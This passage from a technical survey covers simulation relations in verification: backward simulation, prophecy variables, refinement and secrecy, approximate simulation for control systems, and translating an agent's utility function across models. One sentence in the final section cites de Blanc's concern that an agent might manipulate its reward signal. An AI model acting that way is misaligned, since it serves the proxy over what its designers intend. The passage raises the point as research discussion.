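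There are three steps to check. The step b + c –b→ 0 ends in a state related to 0, so some state related to b + c must have a b-step to 0, and b does. Similarly, c has a c-step to 0 that matches b + c –c→ 0. The step a.(b + c) –a→ b + c ends in a state related to both b and c, so a.b + a.c must have an a-step to each, and it does.

To find a run of B for the trace ac, we begin at the final state 0 and pick the related state 0. The third condition then gives c as the previous state and a.b + a.c as the one before that. The second condition guarantees that a.b + a.c is a start state. The same procedure works for every finite run. The first condition ensures there is a related state to begin from. Without it, the empty relation would be a backward simulation between any two systems.

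An infinite run has no last state, so the procedure needs a further condition. For example, suppose a clock ticks forever, and a timer can start at any natural number and counts down to zero, ticking at each step. The relation that pairs the clock's only state with every state of the timer is a backward simulation, because a timer that is at n after a tick could have been at n + 1 before it. Every finite sequence of ticks is a trace of the timer, but the infinite sequence is not.

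Lynch and Vaandrager therefore require the relation to be image-finite, meaning that each state of A is related to only finitely many states of B. Every finite prefix of an infinite run of A has a matching run of B, and image-finiteness leaves only finitely many candidate states at each position. By Kőnig's lemma, some infinite run of B passes through related states at every position. Bengt Jonsson had shown that it is enough for every infinite run of A to pass infinitely often through states that are each related to only finitely many states of B. Lynch and Vaandrager do not adopt this weaker condition because checking it requires reasoning about entire runs again.

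Backward simulation preserves fewer properties than forward simulation. It guarantees trace inclusion, so LTL formulas carry over from the specification to the implementation, but other ACTL* formulas may not. For example, the earlier formula for "the drink is settled as soon as the customer has paid" holds in the specification a.b + a.c but not in the implementation a.(b + c).

### A complete method for trace inclusion

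Each kind of simulation is sufficient by itself in special cases. When every finite trace of A is also a trace of B, a forward simulation from A to B exists if B is deterministic, and a backward simulation exists if A is a forest, meaning that exactly one run leads to each of its states.

Lynch and Vaandrager combine these two cases to cover all systems. If every finite trace of A is also a trace of B, they construct a third system C with a forward simulation from A to C and a backward simulation from C to B. The states of C are the finite traces of A, and each action leads from a trace to that trace extended by the action. The forward simulation exists because C is deterministic, and the backward simulation exists because C is a forest.

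When A is a.(b + c) and B is a.b + a.c, the four states of C are the empty trace, a, ab and ac. The forward simulation from A to C relates b + c to the trace a, and the backward simulation from C to B relates the trace a to both b and c.

For infinite traces, B must also have what Lynch and Vaandrager call finite invisible nondeterminism, which means that B has finitely many start states and that, from any state, a given finite sequence of visible actions can lead to only finitely many states. Under this condition, inclusion of finite traces implies inclusion of infinite ones, and the backward simulation from C to B can be image-finite. The timer violates the condition because it has infinitely many start states.

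The two simulations can also be combined into one relation between states of A and sets of states of B, which avoids constructing C. In the example, this forward-backward simulation relates b + c to the set {b, c}. Putting the backward simulation first also gives a complete method for finite traces. But Lynch and Vaandrager found a case where B has finite invisible nondeterminism and includes all the traces of A, yet no image-finite backward-forward simulation exists. Hasuo's *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations* extends the theory to coalgebras, so that it covers probabilistic systems as well as nondeterministic ones.

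### Prophecy variables

By the mid-1980s, refinement mappings with history variables were an established method. Lamport recalls that Jim Saxe then found a simple example that the method could not handle and devised a more complicated rule for it. Lamport realised that ordinary refinement mappings would still work if he added a new kind of variable to the implementation, one that predicts the future instead of recording the past. He called it a prophecy variable. Nancy Lynch later rediscovered Saxe's rule and used it to eliminate prophecy variables from proofs.

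For a.(b + c), the prophecy variable predicts the drink. After the coin, the state b + c has two versions. The version with the prediction "tea" allows only b, and the version with "coffee" allows only c. A refinement mapping takes the first to the state b of a.b + a.c and the second to the state c.

The prediction must not change which visible runs are possible. In its simplest form, Abadi and Lamport's definition ensures this as follows:

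- Every state of the original system has at least one possible prediction, and only finitely many.
- A start state remains a start state whatever the prediction.
- Every step of the new system is a step of the original one, or changes only the prediction.
- For every original step s → s′ and every prediction p′ that is possible at s′, there is a prediction p at s from which the new system can step to s′ with prediction p′.
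- The liveness requirements stay the same and do not mention the prediction.

The fourth condition runs backwards in time, like the third condition for backward simulation. A prediction may therefore block some steps, as "tea" blocks the coffee step, as long as another prediction allows them. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a backward simulation from A to B exists exactly when one can add prophecy information to A and then find a refinement mapping to B. This equivalence requires finitely many predictions per state only if the backward simulation is image-finite.

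Abadi and Lamport use a counter to explain why the number of possible predictions matters. The counter starts at 0, goes up by one at each step, and may stop at any number up to 9. A prophecy variable can predict how many steps remain. If the counter has no upper limit, the variable needs infinitely many possible values, and adding it changes the visible runs, because the original counter could go on forever but one that starts with the prediction n has to stop after n steps.

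The backward condition is awkward to use. Lamport and Stephan Merz later proposed a simpler kind of prophecy variable that predicts a single choice. Suppose a step of the implementation is "pick a drink d from the menu and serve it". They add a variable p, whose initial value can be any drink on the menu, and replace the step with "serve p, then pick a new value for p from the menu". This removes no visible run, because p can take every value that d could. The designer does not have to reason backwards, and the refinement mapping can use p before the machine serves the drink.

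### What the completeness theorem assumes

Abadi and Lamport's specifications consist of a state machine, which determines the possible steps, and a supplementary property, which usually adds liveness requirements. They proved that if S₁ implements S₂, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S₁ so that a refinement mapping to S₂ exists. The theorem assumes that S₁ is machine closed and that S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism and is internally continuous. Lamport had guessed that the two kinds of variable would be enough but had not suspected that these hypotheses were needed.

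S₁ is machine closed if every finite run of its state machine can continue in a way that satisfies the supplementary property. Suppose S₂ describes a lift that moves one floor at a time. In an S₁ that is not machine closed, the state machine lets the lift jump between any two floors, and the supplementary property excludes every run with a jump of more than one floor. Both specifications allow the same visible runs, so S₁ implements S₂. But a refinement mapping would have to match the jump from floor 1 to floor 3 with a step of S₂'s state machine, which has no such step. Auxiliary variables cannot remove the jump, because they must not prevent any visible run of the state machine.

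Finite invisible nondeterminism has roughly the same meaning here as for Lynch and Vaandrager. After any finite part of a visible run, S₂ has only finitely many possible hidden histories, if we ignore repeated states. The unlimited counter violates this hypothesis. S₂ chooses a hidden number at the start and stops after that many steps. S₁ has no hidden number, but its supplementary property requires the counter to stop eventually, so the visible runs are again the same. A refinement mapping would have to set the hidden number at the start, based on when the counter will stop, and this would take a prophecy variable with infinitely many possible values.

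The third hypothesis, internal continuity, means that if S₂ forbids a complete run, it also forbids either the run's visible part or some finite portion of the run. In Abadi and Lamport's counterexample, S₂ describes a counter with a hidden bit that never changes. The counter must eventually stop if the bit is true and must go on forever if it is false. S₂ therefore forbids a run in which the bit is true and the counter never stops. But it allows the run's visible part, since the bit could have been false, and every finite portion, since the counter might still stop later.

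Let S₁ be a counter that may stop or go on forever, with no hidden bit. It has the same visible runs as S₂, but adding a prophecy variable with the values "will stop" and "will not stop" is not enough to obtain a refinement mapping, because nothing forces the prediction to come true. The counter can start with the prediction "will stop" and still go on forever, since the liveness requirements are not allowed to mention the prediction. A mapping that sets the bit to true in this case produces the run that S₂ forbids.

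Abadi and Lamport show that no other prophecy variable works. For each number n, S₁ has a run that stops at n, and the mapping must take this run to one with the bit true. Since each state has only finitely many predictions, one can choose predictions for the endless run so that every finite part of it is also part of some run that stops. The mapping then sets the bit to true throughout the endless run too.

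These hypotheses are less restrictive for safety properties. Every safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism, and specifications of safety properties are internally continuous. Every property also has a machine-closed specification. One can therefore always prove a safety property with a refinement mapping if the specifications are written suitably. If S₂ is not internally continuous, the method can still show that S₁ satisfies the safety part of S₂, provided the other two hypotheses hold for the state machines. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether anything similar holds for arbitrary liveness properties.

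A specification can also be made internally continuous by allowing every run of its state machine whose visible part was already allowed. For the counter with the hidden bit, the bit can then be true on the endless run, so a mapping that always sets it to true works. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* instead replaces prophecy variables with variables that keep the same value throughout a run, which weakens the requirement of internal continuity.

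### Hyperproperties and the refinement paradox

Trace inclusion guarantees that an implementation has no new visible runs, so it preserves any property defined on individual runs, such as "no run reaches a hazard". It may not preserve a hyperproperty, which is defined on the whole set of runs, because removing runs can make the hyperproperty false.

Secrecy is an example. Suppose a system reads a secret bit and then outputs a bit. An observer who sees only the output learns nothing definite about the secret if every output that can occur with one value of the secret can also occur with the other. Let the specification allow either output whatever the secret is, so that it has four runs. An implementation that always outputs the secret has two:

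| Run | Secret | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |

The specification allows both runs, so the implementation refines it. But the implementation reveals the bit, which the specification keeps secret. A correct refinement of a secure system can therefore be insecure, which is known as the refinement paradox.

Plain simulation does not prevent this. Once the system has read the secret, the implementation can produce only one output, while the specification can produce either, so the specification simulates the implementation at every step. The relation is even a refinement mapping. Bisimulation would rule out the implementation, which cannot match the specification's other output.

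### Preserving hyperproperties against a scheduler

The paradox depends on what resolves the specification's nondeterminism. In concurrent programs, a scheduler does this by choosing each step based on the run so far. Computer scientists often treat the scheduler as an adversary and ask which properties hold whatever it chooses.

Attiya and Enea study this question for programs that use shared objects, such as queues, in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019). An object O₁ strongly refines O₂ if, for every program and every scheduler of the program with O₁, some scheduler of the program with O₂ produces the same set of program traces. So if a hyperproperty (a property of sets of traces) holds for a program with O₂ under every scheduler, it also holds for the program with O₁ under every scheduler.

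Attiya and Enea prove that strong refinement holds exactly when there is a forward simulation from O₁ to O₂. Plain refinement is weaker, since it is equivalent to a forward simulation followed by a backward one. The two coincide when O₂ is deterministic, because plain refinement is then also equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation.

The vending machines show that a backward simulation may not preserve hyperproperties. Suppose a program inserts a coin, tosses a separate fair coin, and then receives a drink. The scheduler can see the result of the toss but cannot influence it. In a.b + a.c, the scheduler has to choose the drink before the toss, so the result cannot affect its choice. In a.(b + c), it can wait for the toss and then serve tea after heads and coffee after tails. The hyperproperty "the drink does not depend on the toss" therefore holds for a.b + a.c under every scheduler,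 but not for a.(b + c), even though the backward simulation G has already shown that a.(b + c) implements a.b + a.c.

In the other direction, a forward simulation shows that a.b + a.c implements a.(b + c). Any scheduler for a.b + a.c picks the drink when the program pays. A scheduler for a.(b + c) can make the same choice then and act on it later, so it produces the same set of traces.

This also explains how the implementation that leaks the secret bit can pass forward simulation. A scheduler for the specification can look at the secret and always choose the output equal to it. The specification therefore guarantees secrecy only for the set of all its runs, not under every scheduler. If the output is meant to be random, the specification should include its probabilities. If a fair coin replaces the free choice, the probabilistic simulation described earlier rejects the leaking implementation,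 because no coupling can match an output that is certain with one that has probability 1/2.

Attiya and Enea's equivalence applies to finite traces. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) also considers infinite traces, for which forward simulation alone is not enough. For example, an object may take hidden steps forever without answering a call, while its specification always answers. A forward simulation can match each hidden step with no step at all, so one can exist even though the answer never comes. The paper adds a progress condition that prevents the implementation from taking hidden steps forever while the specification takes none. With this condition, every scheduler for the implementation has a counterpart for the specification that yields the same program traces. In 2022, Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim gave a weaker progress condition that is both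 necessary and sufficient.

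## Approximate simulation for continuous and hybrid systems

Every relation so far requires matched states to have exactly the same labels, or matched steps to have suitable actions. This is too strict for models whose states are real numbers. If a robot is at 2.00 metres in one model and 2.01 metres in another, neither state can simulate the other once position is part of the label. Measurement error, rounding and simplified equations produce such differences, so two models of the same physical system rarely simulate each other exactly. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) therefore replaced exact matching with matching up to a tolerance.

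### Matching within a tolerance

Suppose each state s has an output y(s), such as a position, and d measures the distance between outputs. As before, every state has at least one step. For a number ε ≥ 0, a relation R is an approximate simulation with precision ε if every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

> d(y(s), y(t)) ≤ ε, and
>
> if s –a→ s′, then there is a state t′ with t –a→ t′ and (s′, t′) in R.

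We write s ⊑_ε t when some such relation contains (s, t). With ε = 0 this is ordinary simulation. Errors must not build up beyond ε, however long the run lasts.

Approximate simulation with a fixed ε > 0 is not transitive. If s ⊑_ε t and t ⊑_δ u, we can conclude only that s ⊑_(ε+δ) u, because the errors add. After ten successive replacements of a model, each with precision 0.1, the final model is guaranteed to simulate the original only with precision 1.

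Universal and existential properties still carry over in the usual directions, but with a margin of ε. If s ⊑_ε t and no run of t comes within ε of a hazard, no run of s reaches the hazard. If s can reach a point that lies at least ε inside a target, t can reach the target.

### Simulation functions

A simulation function V assigns to each pair of states a bound on how far apart their outputs can get if t matches s well. For all s and t, it has to satisfy

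> V(s, t) ≥ d(y(s), y(t)), and
>
> if s –a→ s′, then there is a state t′ with t –a→ t′ and V(s′, t′) ≤ V(s, t).

V(s, t) is an upper bound on the distance between the current outputs of s and t, and matched steps do not increase V. For every ε, the set of pairs with V(s, t) ≤ ε, called a sublevel set of V, is therefore an approximate simulation with precision ε. The outputs of each pair in the set are within ε of each other, and every step from s to s′ has a matching step from t to t′ with V(s′, t′) ≤ V(s, t) ≤ ε, so the next pair is also in the set.

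Girard and Pappas compare simulation functions to Lyapunov functions, which never increase as a system runs and which engineers use to prove that the system is stable. Methods for finding Lyapunov functions can therefore help find simulation functions.

The smallest simulation function has a natural description as a game. Alice picks steps of s to drive the outputs apart, and Bob picks matching steps of t to keep them close. The value at (s, t) is the largest difference that Alice can force. To compute it, one starts with f₀(s, t) = d(y(s), y(t)) and repeats

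> fₖ₊₁(s, t) = max{ d(y(s), y(t)), sup inf fₖ(s′, t′) },

where the supremum ranges over the steps of s and the infimum over the matching steps of t. On finite systems this stops after finitely many rounds, like the deletion procedure for exact simulation. On infinite systems it may only converge, so engineers usually look for a larger simulation function that is easier to find and accept a looser bound.

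### Rounding errors that settle and rounding errors that grow

Consider a detailed system x′ = 0.5x + u, where x is the current state, u the input and x′ the next state. A simpler system keeps its state z on a grid with points 0.2 apart, so it rounds each result by at most 0.1:

> z′ = 0.5z + u + r, with |r| ≤ 0.1.

If both systems receive the same input, then x′ − z′ = 0.5(x − z) − r, so an error of at most ε becomes at most 0.5ε + 0.1. The relation |x − z| ≤ ε is an approximate simulation if 0.5ε + 0.1 ≤ ε, and the smallest ε that satisfies this is 0.2. Starting from x = z, the worst possible errors are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, which approach 0.2 but never reach it.

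The distance |x − z| is not a simulation function, because rounding can raise it from 0 to 0.1. But V(x, z) = max(|x − z|, 0.2) is one, because a distance of at most 0.2 stays at most 0.2 and a larger distance shrinks.

With the factor 1.5 in place of 0.5, the condition becomes 1.5ε + 0.1 ≤ ε, which no ε ≥ 0 satisfies. The worst possible errors over the first three steps are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.475, and after ten steps the worst possible error exceeds 11. Once the error is above 0.2, it grows at every step, even if rounding partly offsets the growth.

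The detailed system can avoid this if its input may depend on the current error. Let v be the input of the simple system, and let the detailed system use

> u = v − (x − z).

Then x′ = 1.5x + v − (x − z) = 0.5x + z + v, and z′ = 1.5z + v + r. Subtracting gives x′ − z′ = 0.5(x − z) − r, as in the first case, so ε = 0.2 works again.

### Planning on a simple model

The rule u = v − (x − z) is an example of an interface function. As *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) defines it, an interface takes an action of the first system and the current states of both systems, and gives an action for the second system that keeps the two states related. In hierarchical control, an engineer plans on the simple system and uses an interface to make the detailed system follow:

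1. Shrink the target by ε on every side, and enlarge each hazard by ε.
2. Find a plan for the simple system that reaches the smaller target and avoids the larger hazards.
3. Run the simple system alongside the detailed one, and apply the interface at every step.

Suppose the detailed system x′ = 1.5x + u must reach the interval from 2 to 3 without reaching 4. With ε = 0.2, the plan must bring z into the interval from 2.2 to 2.8 and keep it below 3.8. Since x stays within 0.2 of z, x then reaches its target and stays below 4. The planner starts z at the grid point nearest to x, so the initial error is at most 0.1.

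A target narrower than 0.4 disappears when shrunk by the margins, so the planner finds no plan even if the detailed system could reach the target. The planner's choice of v is also restricted, because the interface can change v by up to 0.2. If the motor can only deliver inputs between −1 and 1, the planner has to keep v between −0.8 and 0.8.

When the two systems can be of any kind, it is hard to construct an interface and a simulation function for them, and *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) describes the general problem as unsolved. For linear systems, the conditions are well understood, and the construction starts from a feedback rule that stabilises the detailed system. In the example, subtracting x − z stabilises it by reducing the factor from 1.5 to 0.5. The general error bound also contains a term that grows with the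 simple system's inputs.

An example in *Equivalence of dynamical systems by bisimulation* (van der Schaft, 2004) suggests why large inputs cause problems. A free input sets the speed of a point directly in one system, but only its acceleration in the other. The first system can simulate the second by copying its speed at every moment, but the second cannot simulate the first because its speed at any moment is already determined by its state. Both systems can still produce the same smooth trajectories. A planner that treats a heavy vehicle as a point with no inertia may command it to reverse instantly, and the vehicle can follow only with an error that depends on how fast the point moves.

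### The direction that each use needs

Let D be the detailed system and A the simple one. Planning and verification need approximate simulation in opposite directions.

| Use | Relation needed | Adjustment made on A |
|---|---|---|
| Plan on A and let D follow | A ⊑_ε D | shrink the target by ε |
| Show on A that D is safe | D ⊑_ε A | enlarge the hazard by ε |

For planning, the detailed system D must be able to track whatever the simple system A does. If the environment also makes choices, the relation needs the quantifiers of alternating simulation. For verification, A must cover everything D might do. *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) treats these as separate requirements on A. A simulation function and an interface ensure that D can follow A, and another relation ensures that A preserves all output behaviours of D. The simulation function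 is local, so the error bound holds only while A's output stays in a chosen region.

Girard and Pappas tested approximate simulation for verification on a linear system with 100 state variables. They replaced it with a six-dimensional system and then a ten-dimensional one, and bounded the error of each. The six-dimensional approximation was too coarse to show that the original avoided the unsafe region, but the ten-dimensional one succeeded. Computing the reachable outputs of the original took 51 seconds, while the ten-dimensional check took about 4 seconds, including the error bound. If the original had stayed further from the unsafe region, the six-dimensional approximation might have been enough.

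The tolerance can also apply to one side only. The order-based comparison in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* lets each output of the first system exceed the matching output of the second by at most ε. To show that the first system stays within an upper limit, one then has to show that the second stays at least ε below that limit.

### Zero distance in both directions

The directed distance from S to T is the infimum of all ε for which S ⊑_ε T. It may be zero from S to T and large from T to S. *Simulation distances* (2020) also extends the simulation preorder to a real-valued distance between a system and its specification. The bisimulation distance is the infimum of all ε for which a single relation is an ε-approximate simulation in both directions. It is never smaller than either directed distance, and for deterministic systems it equals the larger of the two.

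In general, the bisimulation distance can be larger than both directed distances. Suppose the systems S and T from the trap example output 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They simulate each other, so both directed distances are zero, even though only T has a state from which the goal cannot be reached. The bisimulation distance is 1, because a relation with precision below 1 can pair only states with equal outputs. Such a relation would have to be an exact bisimulation, and no bisimulation relates s₀ and t₀.

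A directed distance of zero does not always imply exact simulation either. Suppose s moves to a state whose output is 0 forever, while t can move to states whose outputs stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on forever. For every ε above zero, t can match s to within ε, but it cannot match s exactly. Girard and Pappas prove that zero distance does imply simulation for systems they call regular. Among other conditions, the possible next states of a regular system must form a compact set that varies continuously with the current state. In this example, adding a state whose output stays at 0 to t's options gives t an exact match. All finite systems are regular, so the trap shows that mutual simulation does not imply bisimulation even for regular systems.

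Linearity can make mutual simulation imply bisimilarity. Van der Schaft considers linear systems with disturbances, which act as nondeterministic choice, and requires every simulation to be a linear subspace. If two such systems simulate each other, adding every pair in one simulation to every reversed pair in the other gives a bisimulation between them.

The proof is easiest to follow in discrete time. Let (x₁, x₂) come from the simulation in which the second system matches the first, and let (w₁, w₂) be a reversed pair from the other simulation. Suppose the first system moves from x₁ + w₁ with disturbance d.

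1. Let w₂ move with no disturbance. The first system can match this from w₁ with some disturbance e.
2. Let x₁ move with the remaining disturbance, d − e. The second system can match this from x₂ with some disturbance g.
3. Add the two moves. The first system has moved from x₁ + w₁ with disturbance d, the second has moved from x₂ + w₂ with disturbance g, and the new states are again a sum of the required kind.

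The same argument works with the systems exchanged. It requires the disturbances to be unbounded, because d − e may exceed a bound that d and e both satisfy.

*S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) uses the two directed distances for different purposes. It divides a continuous state space into a fixed number of cells and builds a finite model that can move to every cell the real system might enter. The finite model therefore simulates the real system exactly. The distance in the other direction measures how far the finite model's extra runs are from real ones, and the method moves the cell boundaries to reduce it. Because this distance is slow to compute and gives no usable gradient, the method optimises a smooth proxy, which correlated strongly with the true distance in three case studies. The method assumes that the system's equations, including its controller, are known and that the system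 has no random or unknown disturbances.

### Jumps and flows

A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden switches. A thermostat, for example, has two modes, "heater on" and "heater off". Within each mode the temperature follows a differential equation, and at certain temperatures the thermostat jumps to the other mode. We can treat a hybrid system as a transition system with two kinds of step, flows that last for some length of time and jumps that take no time. A simulation function must not increase along matched flows or across matched jumps.

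Jumps are harder to handle, because a small error can make one model switch while the other does not. Suppose a detailed thermostat turns its heater on exactly when the temperature falls to 18 degrees, and a simpler one is to simulate it with precision 0.2. When the detailed thermostat switches, the temperature in the simpler one may be anywhere between 17.8 and 18.2, so the simpler one must be able to switch anywhere in this range and must not be forced to switch before it reaches 17.8. This extra freedom makes the relation directional. If the simpler thermostat switches at 18.2 while the detailed one is at 18.3, the detailed one cannot match the switch, because it switches only at 18.

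In *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007) use simulation functions to characterise approximate simulation between hybrid systems. They report effective algorithms for several classes of system.

### Random disturbances

If noise can be arbitrarily large, no finite ε bounds the error on every run, but one can still bound the probability of a large error. Let V be at least the output distance, and suppose that under matched steps its expected next value never exceeds its current value. If V starts at V₀, the probability that the outputs are ever ε or more apart is at most V₀/ε. For V₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 5 per cent.

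Persistent noise usually raises the expected value a little at each step. If it adds at most c per step, the bound for a run of N steps becomes (V₀ + cN)/ε. With c = 0.0001, the bound is 10 per cent after 100 steps and 100 per cent after 1,900, at which point it no longer excludes anything. The couplings used for probabilistic simulation also apply here, since the expected value depends on how one pairs the random outcomes of the two systems.

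*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) includes probability in its definition of the simulation relation. Every run of the unknown system must have a matching run of a finite model. Whenever the finite model is in its goal region, the unknown system must be in its own goal region with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the unknown system is unsafe, the finite model must also be unsafe with probability at least 1 − δ. These conditions apply at each time step, so without further assumptions they do not bound the probability of at least one mismatch during a long run.

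### Learning simulation functions from data

All these calculations require the equations of the detailed system. Recent methods instead construct the simple system, the simulation function and the interface from recorded inputs and states. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) needs only two recorded trajectories if the data meet a rank condition. Such conditions exclude uninformative recordings. For instance, data in which u always equals −x cannot determine both a and b in x′ = ax + bu, because the equation becomes x′ = (a − b)x and only the difference a − b can be found.

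*From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control* (Samari, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) uses one noisy trajectory of a linear system with unknown dynamics and disturbances. Its method solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, to find the simple system, the simulation function and the interface together, without first estimating the system's equations. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, and one of its two test cases is a circuit of chained inverter gates with 20 state variables.

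These methods need less data because they assume a good deal about the system. They require recordings of the full state, which sensors may not provide. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), methods that learn models related to the real system by simulation typically require such recordings, and most also divide the state space into cells.

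### Measuring the gap between a model and a simulator

Another approach keeps an existing model and measures how wrong it is. Let f(x, u) be the next state according to a simple mathematical model, and f̂(x, u) the next state in a detailed physics simulator. A simulation-gap function γ bounds the difference in each coordinate i:

> |f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u).

The engineer then designs a controller for the simple model with an added disturbance of size up to γ. This disturbance plays the same role as the rounding error above.

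Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, represent γ by a neural network. They compare model and simulator on a fine grid of states and inputs and train the network to stay above every measured gap. To cover the points in between, they add a margin based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the gap and the network's output can change. For a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator, the grid has more than 180 million state-input pairs, and data collection and training took about a day and a half. A controller designed without γ drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, but one designed with γ reached the target.

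The bound is loose. The network's values at the sampled points are at most 0.11 and 0.08 for the two coordinates, but the published constants add a margin of about 0.2. For the first coordinate, the total can be about 0.3, as far as the robot can travel in one step. The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constants, some of which the method estimates from the same kind of data. If the true gap changes faster than the estimate allows, the bound can fail between sampled points.

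Simulators often include random sensor and motor errors, which this method ignores. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller based on a deterministic gap 1,000 times from one starting position, and 44 runs ended in a collision. Their method runs the simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and input and bounds the gap between the model and the average outcome. With a controller based on this bound, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision.

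The reported guarantee of 95.95 per cent covers only the average trajectory, which can avoid an obstacle even when some individual runs hit it. The guarantee also assumes a known bound on the variance, but this bound is estimated from data. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to limit the chance of a bad estimate at one state and input, then applies the same probability to all states and inputs at once, even though the chance that at least one of many estimates is bad can be much higher. Covering the robot's state space at the stated spacing takes a minimum of almost five million points. With 441 inputs and 1,000 runs for each state-input pair, this makes over two trillion simulated steps, which is hard to reconcile with the reported data collection time of about 8.7 hours.

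Both papers measure the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, not a physical robot. Their guarantees extend to the robot only if the simulator is accurate, and both leave measurements on real systems to future work.

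## Translating a utility function by making two models predict each other

A simulation-gap function measures how much the predictions of two models differ when the models share the same states. It does not help an agent whose goal refers to states that its new model no longer contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that was taught classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its old model defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. The agent has to restate its goal before it can plan with the new model.

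An agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its sensor inputs, since these stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* cites de Blanc's problem and avoids it through its choice of reward functions.

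De Blanc instead translates the utility function. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U a function that gives each old state a utility. Given a map φ from new states to old ones, the agent can evaluate a new state by translating it and then applying U. The map may be stochastic, in which case φ(x | y) is the probability that the new state y translates to the old state x, and the new utility is an average:

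> (U∘φ)(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) U(x).

Mathematicians call this pulling U back along φ. The difficult part is finding φ.

### Finite state models and the objective

De Blanc considers finite state models, which work in discrete steps. At each step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the new state. The new state and the reading can both be random. The two models have the same actions and possible readings.

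For each action a, the matrix Tᵃ gives the probabilities of the next states, with one column per current state. The matrix A gives the probabilities of the readings, also with one column per current state. The subscripts 0 and 1 refer to the old and new models.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. φ should be an isomorphism when the models are isomorphic, and close to one when they are nearly isomorphic. He argues that two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

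His method also uses a second map, from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹ although it may not be an inverse, so we write ψ. With both maps, each model can predict the other's behaviour. To predict a step of the new model, we translate its current state with φ, apply the old model's transition, and translate the result back with ψ. This gives the matrix ψT₀ᵃφ, which should be close to T₁ᵃ. Likewise, φT₁ᵃψ should be close to T₀ᵃ.

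To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

> D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences between their columns. The method looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

> Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The formula printed in the paper has ψA₀φ instead of A₀φ, and φA₁ψ instead of A₁ψ. These products are not defined in general. A₀φ gives probabilities of sensor readings, while ψ can translate only old states. In the prose, De Blanc asks for A₀φ to be close to A₁ and A₁ψ to be close to A₀. This makes sense and is the version above.

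### Four positions or five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The corridor has four positions in the old model and five in the new one. The agent can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

A hill-climbing program started from random maps and changed them to reduce the objective. It found several local optima, and after ten runs the best φ was as follows, with positions numbered from the left:

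| New position | Translation into the old model | U∘φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition. He also mentions a less plausible alternative, that the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it expected. "At the right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same position only in the old model. The sensor terms favour the first interpretation, because only the right end produces the sensor reading "right end".

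The translation is much less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent is at new position 2 and moves right. The translated prediction starts from old position 2, moves to old position 3, and returns through ψ, which sends old position 3 to new position 4 with probability 0.715 and to new position 3 with probability 0.283. The agent is therefore most likely predicted to skip new position 3. This does not affect U∘φ here, because U is 0 at both middle positions of the old corridor. If the goal had been to stand at old position 2, U∘φ would have been 1 at new position 2 and about 0.5 at new position 3.

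### Neither corridor simulates the other

If sensor readings serve as labels, an exact simulation between the two corridors can relate only states with equal readings. Three moves right from the left end take the agent to the right end of the four-position corridor, but only to position 4 of the five-position one, where the reading is "neither". Both models are deterministic, so no other matching steps are available, and neither left end simulates the other.

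No state of either corridor simulates any state of the other. From any pair of states, four moves left take both models to their left ends, and three moves right then produce different readings.

So none of the preservation theorems for exact simulation applies, and each goal needs its own check. "Stand at the right end" transfers, because an agent that keeps moving right gets there in both corridors. "Arrive within three moves" does not transfer if the agent starts at the left end, because no run in the new corridor gets from there to the right end in time. Adding a move counter to the states of both models would let a utility function express the deadline, and U∘φ would still assign a value to every new state, but the goal would remain unreachable from the left end.

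The objective compares predictions for one step at a time, so it does not directly penalise this failure. If we translate the left end into the old model, move right three times and translate back, we predict that the agent has arrived, but in the new model it still has one move to go.

### Two maps that need not be inverses

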